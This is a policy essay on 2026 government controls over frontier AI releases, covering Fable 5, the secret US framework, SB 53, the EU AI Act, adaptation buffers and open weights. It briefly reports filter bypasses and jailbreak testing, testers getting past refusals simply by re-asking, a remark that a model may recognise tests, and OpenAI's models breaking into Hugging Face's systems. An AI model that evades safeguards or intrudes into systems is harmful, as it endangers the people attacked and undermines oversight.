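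Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more innocent coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major models, computing power for testing, and quick warnings about new ways around its filters. It also reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack as Fable 5. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. The evidence comes from the company that wanted the controls lifted, but the government hasn't published any of its own.

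### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order. Before announcing the models on 26 June, it showed them to the government and gave officials its partners' names. Mayer Brown, without naming the company, quotes its explanation that the limited release was a "short-term step" and the best way to reach more users within weeks. The government later cleared the models for wider release.

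Lutnick described the Fable decision in similar terms. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. An official would describe a licence in the same way, although an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed licensing.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but kept the text secret and wouldn't say when companies would start using it. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes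 the official list, which includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. Protect Democracy had also asked for records showing the framework's legal authority but received none.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Companies can still legally decline to take part, but few are likely to do so because they have seen the government shut down a rival's main product in an evening.

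### How the process measures up

No court has decided whether access to a hosted model is speech, so the Constitution may or may not have required the four safeguards in June. They are still a good test of any system for approving releases, since they prevent the most obvious abuses.

**Clear standards.** The administration published no clear standards. Lutnick didn't say in his letter which abilities made a model unacceptable, so other developers couldn't tell whether they would be restricted next. The administration has good reason to keep the questions in its hacking test secret, but it could publish who is covered, how long a review takes and what happens to a model that fails.

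**A prompt decision.** The controls lasted 18 days, much less time than ordinary rulemaking takes. But both models were unavailable to most users throughout, and the government had no deadline for deciding. If a restriction stays in force until officials decide, they can ban something by delaying their decision.

**Access to a court.** Legion LegalTech sued, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Congress has exempted export decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies, so a company has to argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers. OpenAI had even less to challenge in court because it had agreed to a request. The Supreme Court has held that informal pressure can amount to censorship, but a company that wants quick approval for its next model has little reason to make that argument.

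The June letter put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to get a licence or change officials' minds without knowing exactly what they objected to.

The government's best defence is urgency. If officials believed that anyone could turn a public model into a weapon, they couldn't wait months for a hearing. That would justify acting before one, but Anthropic should still have promptly received the evidence and a chance to answer it. Urgency also doesn't explain why the framework was still secret in November.

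The administration made things worse by appearing to single out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the motive was revenge, but published standards would have made it much easier to tell whether it was.

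Even Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as Congress sets up a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to act. A law with the four safeguards could let officials suspend a hosted model at once for a fixed number of days, then require them to present specific evidence to a court to extend the suspension. Officials could act as quickly as they did in June, but they couldn't rely on a secret standard.

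### California and the European Union

Other governments have passed laws that set out their rules in advance. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, and the EU's AI Act includes a chapter on general-purpose models. Neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
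| Duties around a release | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and secure it against theft |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report without undue delay |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
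| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and it also protects employees who report serious dangers. Each company chooses its own limits, and the state can fine it for breaking its published promises or misleading the public about catastrophic risks. But a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it can release almost anything. The law does little to prevent bad decisions, though it makes them easier for outsiders to notice. It also avoids most of the problems with prior restraint, because it requires companies to publish more without forbidding any publication.

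The EU's AI Act requires companies to manage their risks as well as describe them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, demand changes, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. It can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding. Companies have a right to be heard and can appeal to the EU's courts, so the Act comes closer to the four safeguards than the American process did. It is weaker on clear standards, because "systemic risk" is a broad term and companies can't be sure in advance how much risk the Act allows. Models built only for scientific research are exempt.

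The Commission's power to recall a model is of little use once people have downloaded the weights, so it would have to act before an open release. It has some chance to do so, because developers must notify it within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that they will, which can be well before the model is ready.

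## When should a restriction be lifted or tightened?

A sound decision about access can be wrong six months later because rivals have built equivalent models, costs have fallen, defenders have repaired the systems a model could attack, or people have found uses that nobody had considered. Navaie's form requires a committee to set a date for reconsidering its decision, but doesn't specify what should lead the committee to change it.

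### How quickly rivals catch up

Withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities scarce only until another developer publishes the weights of a model that can do the same things. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on a general index of capability, according to Epoch AI. The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

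*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The longer figure is probably closer to the truth, because some models may have seen the public questions in training.

An average can also hide sudden jumps. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps it has seen, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat them. Counting from its August release, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of early 2026, before either jump. A US government evaluation by CAISI found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

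### How quickly costs fall

Existing abilities get cheaper to use even if nobody publishes a better model. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a difficult science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

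That rate comes from five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, so it may not hold for hacking or biology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices only roughly halve each year, and that the price of a completed task has stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. But an attacker who needs only a fixed level of ability can choose the cheapest model that reaches it, so Epoch AI's figure is a better guide to misuse than the price an average customer pays.

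Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear, since the leading companies' models are getting cheaper too. That may be true of the threat to those companies' business, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a cheap hosted model still has its developer's filters. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

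### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that these trends make it hopeless to keep a dangerous ability scarce for ever. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few developers who can afford the largest training runs. But to keep terrorists from hacking a power grid, it has to control more people every year, as AI that can do this gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

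Toner accepts that the danger is real and would use the adaptation buffer to prepare for it. This buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help power and water companies improve their security, build the newest AI into ordinary defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against biological threats, they can screen DNA orders, develop vaccines that work on many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous capabilities.

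The obvious objection is that a delay is wasted unless someone uses it. Suppose a new model can break into a certain number of computer systems, and an open-weight equivalent arrives nine months later. If defenders halve the number of exposed systems every three months, the share still exposed after *t* months is

2^(−*t*/3)

After nine months, that is 12.5%. If the defenders do nothing, it is 100%, and the restriction has cost honest users nine months of access only to postpone the attacks. Other assumptions give these results:

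| What defenders do | When an open equivalent arrives | Systems still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nine months | 100% |
| Halve exposure every three months | Four months | 40% |
| Halve exposure every three months | Nine months | 12.5% |
| Halve exposure every three months | Twelve months | 6.25% |
| Halve exposure every two months | Nine months | 4.4% |

Here, speeding up repairs from three months to two does more good than keeping the capability scarce for another three months. Each further delay also helps less. The first three months remove half of the original exposure and the fourth three months remove only a sixteenth, while honest users lose about as much each time. Even if defenders use the delay well, honest users' losses eventually outweigh the benefit of extending it.

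Real repairs are unlikely to follow such a smooth curve. The easy ones usually come first, and the last unrepaired systems may belong to organisations that can't fix them. Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Toner also concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or a new technique suddenly makes existing public models better at hacking.

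### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available. The model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers, and wanted defenders to have them first.

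Outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic needed to restrict Claude Mythos. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but found the danger credible. Maintainers of major open-source programs had begun to receive many good AI-written security reports, and Willison traced one of Anthropic's examples to a real fix in 27-year-old code. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

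AISI's tests are better evidence than either opinion, and they support Anthropic's view of the size of the jump. They also suggest that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than the decision to restrict it implied, since GPT-5.5 showed a comparable jump and OpenAI released it to the public, with filters, on 23 April.

Anthropic began with about 50 partners, $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent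 $1.5 million transfer.

Open-source projects repaired much less. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to their maintainers, 75 (14%) had patches, though many of the reports were recent.

Companies also fixed many flaws without the restricted model. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 with Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to everyone. Anthropic says they were fast mainly because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. So the buffer was most useful to organisations that had both early access and their own programmers.

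In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. That is about a thousand times as many as it had given access.

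### The release of Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. It said its safeguards had become strong enough. Separate AI systems check each request, and if it concerns hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic, this happened in less than 5% of sessions. The company had paid outsiders to attack the safeguards, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on forbidden requests in general, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

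The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 in place of Mythos Preview, at less than half the price. A company executive told Axios there was no clear timeline for a broader trusted access program (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

In April, Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public. In June, it narrowed the restriction to some of the model's answers. The narrower restriction is better targeted, because a novelist or an accountant loses nothing when the model refuses to attack a network. The nine weeks in between gave Anthropic time to build better filters and gave defenders time to repair software.

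Anthropic tightened the rules for biology in the same release. It had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was "no longer certain" that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect a virus's outer shell better than specialised programs did, without being trained for the task. This skill is useful in gene therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It accepted that this would frustrate legitimate scientists and promised some of them access without those filters.

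Three days after the release, the government's export controls forced both models offline. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter hacking filter.

### Did Anthropic set the conditions in advance?

Anthropic did say in April what kind of progress it needed before a wider release. It didn't say how much.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said about safeguards | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | It needed progress on ones that "detect and block" the most dangerous outputs | Gave Mythos Preview to selected partners |
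| 22 May | It needed "far stronger" ones, and no company had them | Kept the restriction |
| 2 June | It needed "highly robust" ones, which it had yet to develop | Added about 150 partners |
| 9 June | They were "now robust enough for a general release" | Released Fable 5 |

The last two statements are a week apart. Perhaps the final test results arrived that week, or the earlier announcement was out of date when it appeared. Or Anthropic may have lowered its standard because rivals were catching up or customers were waiting. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company never published a figure that the safeguards had to reach.

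Anthropic also made its aim more modest. In its June announcement, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that its goal was to make any remaining ones slow and costly enough for it to catch them before widespread use. This goal is sensible for a hosted service, which can cut off an attacker. It would have been more convincing if Anthropic had stated it in April, along with how many hours testers had to try without success and which outside organisation had to agree.

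None of the published conditions mentioned repairs. Maintainers haven't patched most of the reported flaws, and those flaws determine how much damage follows if the filters fail. A company that justifies a delay by the need to repair software should also say how much must be repaired before the delay ends.

### What should trigger a review

Whoever restricts access can commit in advance to reconsider after certain events. The five most plausible triggers have different weaknesses:

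| Trigger | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can forget the restriction or put off the review | The danger may not have changed by then |
| The same capability elsewhere | Shows when a restriction has stopped preventing much | Companies may exaggerate how similar a rival's model is |
| A defence in place | Matches the purpose of the delay | The defence may never arrive, or may reach only large organisations |
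| A new test result | Can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt | The test may be too small, or the model may recognise it |
| An incident | Shows what people really do with a model | It comes after the harm, and quiet months prove little |

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for a fixed period of two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in the meantime. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a release. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

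Two weeks is long enough to test some safeguards but gives defenders very little time to adapt. By Anthropic's figures, maintainers need two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw, and users must then install the patch. If defenders halve their exposure every three months, two weeks removes only about 10% of it. Z.ai nevertheless published the weights on schedule, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

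A trigger based on defences would suit hacking better, but it needs reliable figures. VulnCheck found that, about five months into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws had received only two bulk updates, and its reveal dates weren't the dates the findings appeared there. If a restriction is tied to repairs, an independent body should measure the share of exposed systems that are now safe, including those of small organisations.

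Incidents are a good reason to tighten a restriction, but the lack of an increase in incidents is a much weaker reason to loosen one. According to Epoch AI data linked in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cyber incidents had been flat since the release of Fable 5. That could mean the filters were working, attackers were slow to change their methods, or victims hadn't yet noticed the attacks. Four months of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

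It makes sense to combine the triggers. A fixed date guarantees a review, and any of the other four can bring it forward. If nobody carries out the review, the default should depend on what is being withheld. A paper could be published automatically, because otherwise neglect could delay it for years, as might have happened to the wartime plutonium papers if Tate hadn't acted. Weights should stay private until someone decides to release them, because their release can't be undone.

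### Fixed numbers and fast computers

A numerical threshold seems like the simplest trigger. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, partly because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, sellers needed a licence to supply computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

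Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop surrounded by tanks, because it was fast enough to fall under the controls. The government announced a new limit of 6,500 MTOPS that year, then 12,500 and 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. The limit had risen 95-fold in six years. Congress required a 180-day wait before a higher limit took effect, so each new limit was already partly out of date by then.

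Raising the limit spared sellers a lot of pointless paperwork, but the computers were still as useful for designing weapons in 2002 as they had been in 1996. The government raised the limit because it could no longer keep such machines scarce. Toner makes this point about fixed capabilities. The change is faster in AI. At a 13-fold drop each year, costs fall by a factor of 95 in about 21 months.

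The legal thresholds for AI count the calculations used in training, but as training methods improve, developers can build a more capable model with fewer calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations in 2023 and that training the open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ in 2026, about a quarter as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore cover GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5, unless the Commission used its separate power to designate a model below the threshold.

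A numerical threshold can be useful for deciding which models to examine, because a developer knows before training ends whether a model will cross it, but it is a poor way to decide which models to restrict. Legislators who use one should say who will update it, how often, and what evidence of danger would bring a smaller model under the rules.

### Why open weights allow no tightening

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, change its filters and bring it back, but Z.ai cannot do this with GLM-5.3. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their source code first, which used to be fairly safe because few people could work out an attack from a fix so quickly.

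If a hosted model had done this, its developer could have blocked such requests the same day. Z.ai can put better safeguards in its next model, but anyone who has GLM-5.3 can keep using it. Refusals trained into an open-weight model don't help much either. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

Once a model's weights are public, any tightening has to happen elsewhere. For example, Firefox's developers could keep a fix private until the update is ready, though this would make it harder for volunteers to check their work. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders more strictly, and the police can prosecute attackers. These measures may work well, but they move the burden from one developer to everyone who might be a target.

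Many honest users want open weights because nobody can take them away. AISI lists this as a benefit, since a hospital or laboratory can rely on a model that its supplier can't alter or discontinue. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. A defender in that position doesn't want to depend on a company that might close its account.

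Because released weights cannot be recalled, a developer has to review an open-weight model before release and consider what people may be able to do with it later as well as what it can do now. Staged release helps only if the developer is willing to stop between stages. OpenAI could have withheld the largest GPT-2 model for longer, but it could not have taken back the smaller ones. Offering the model as a hosted service for a few months first would show how people use it while the developer can still change its mind. If an equally capable open-weight model appears during those months, the developer loses little by having waited and has less reason to keep its own weights private.
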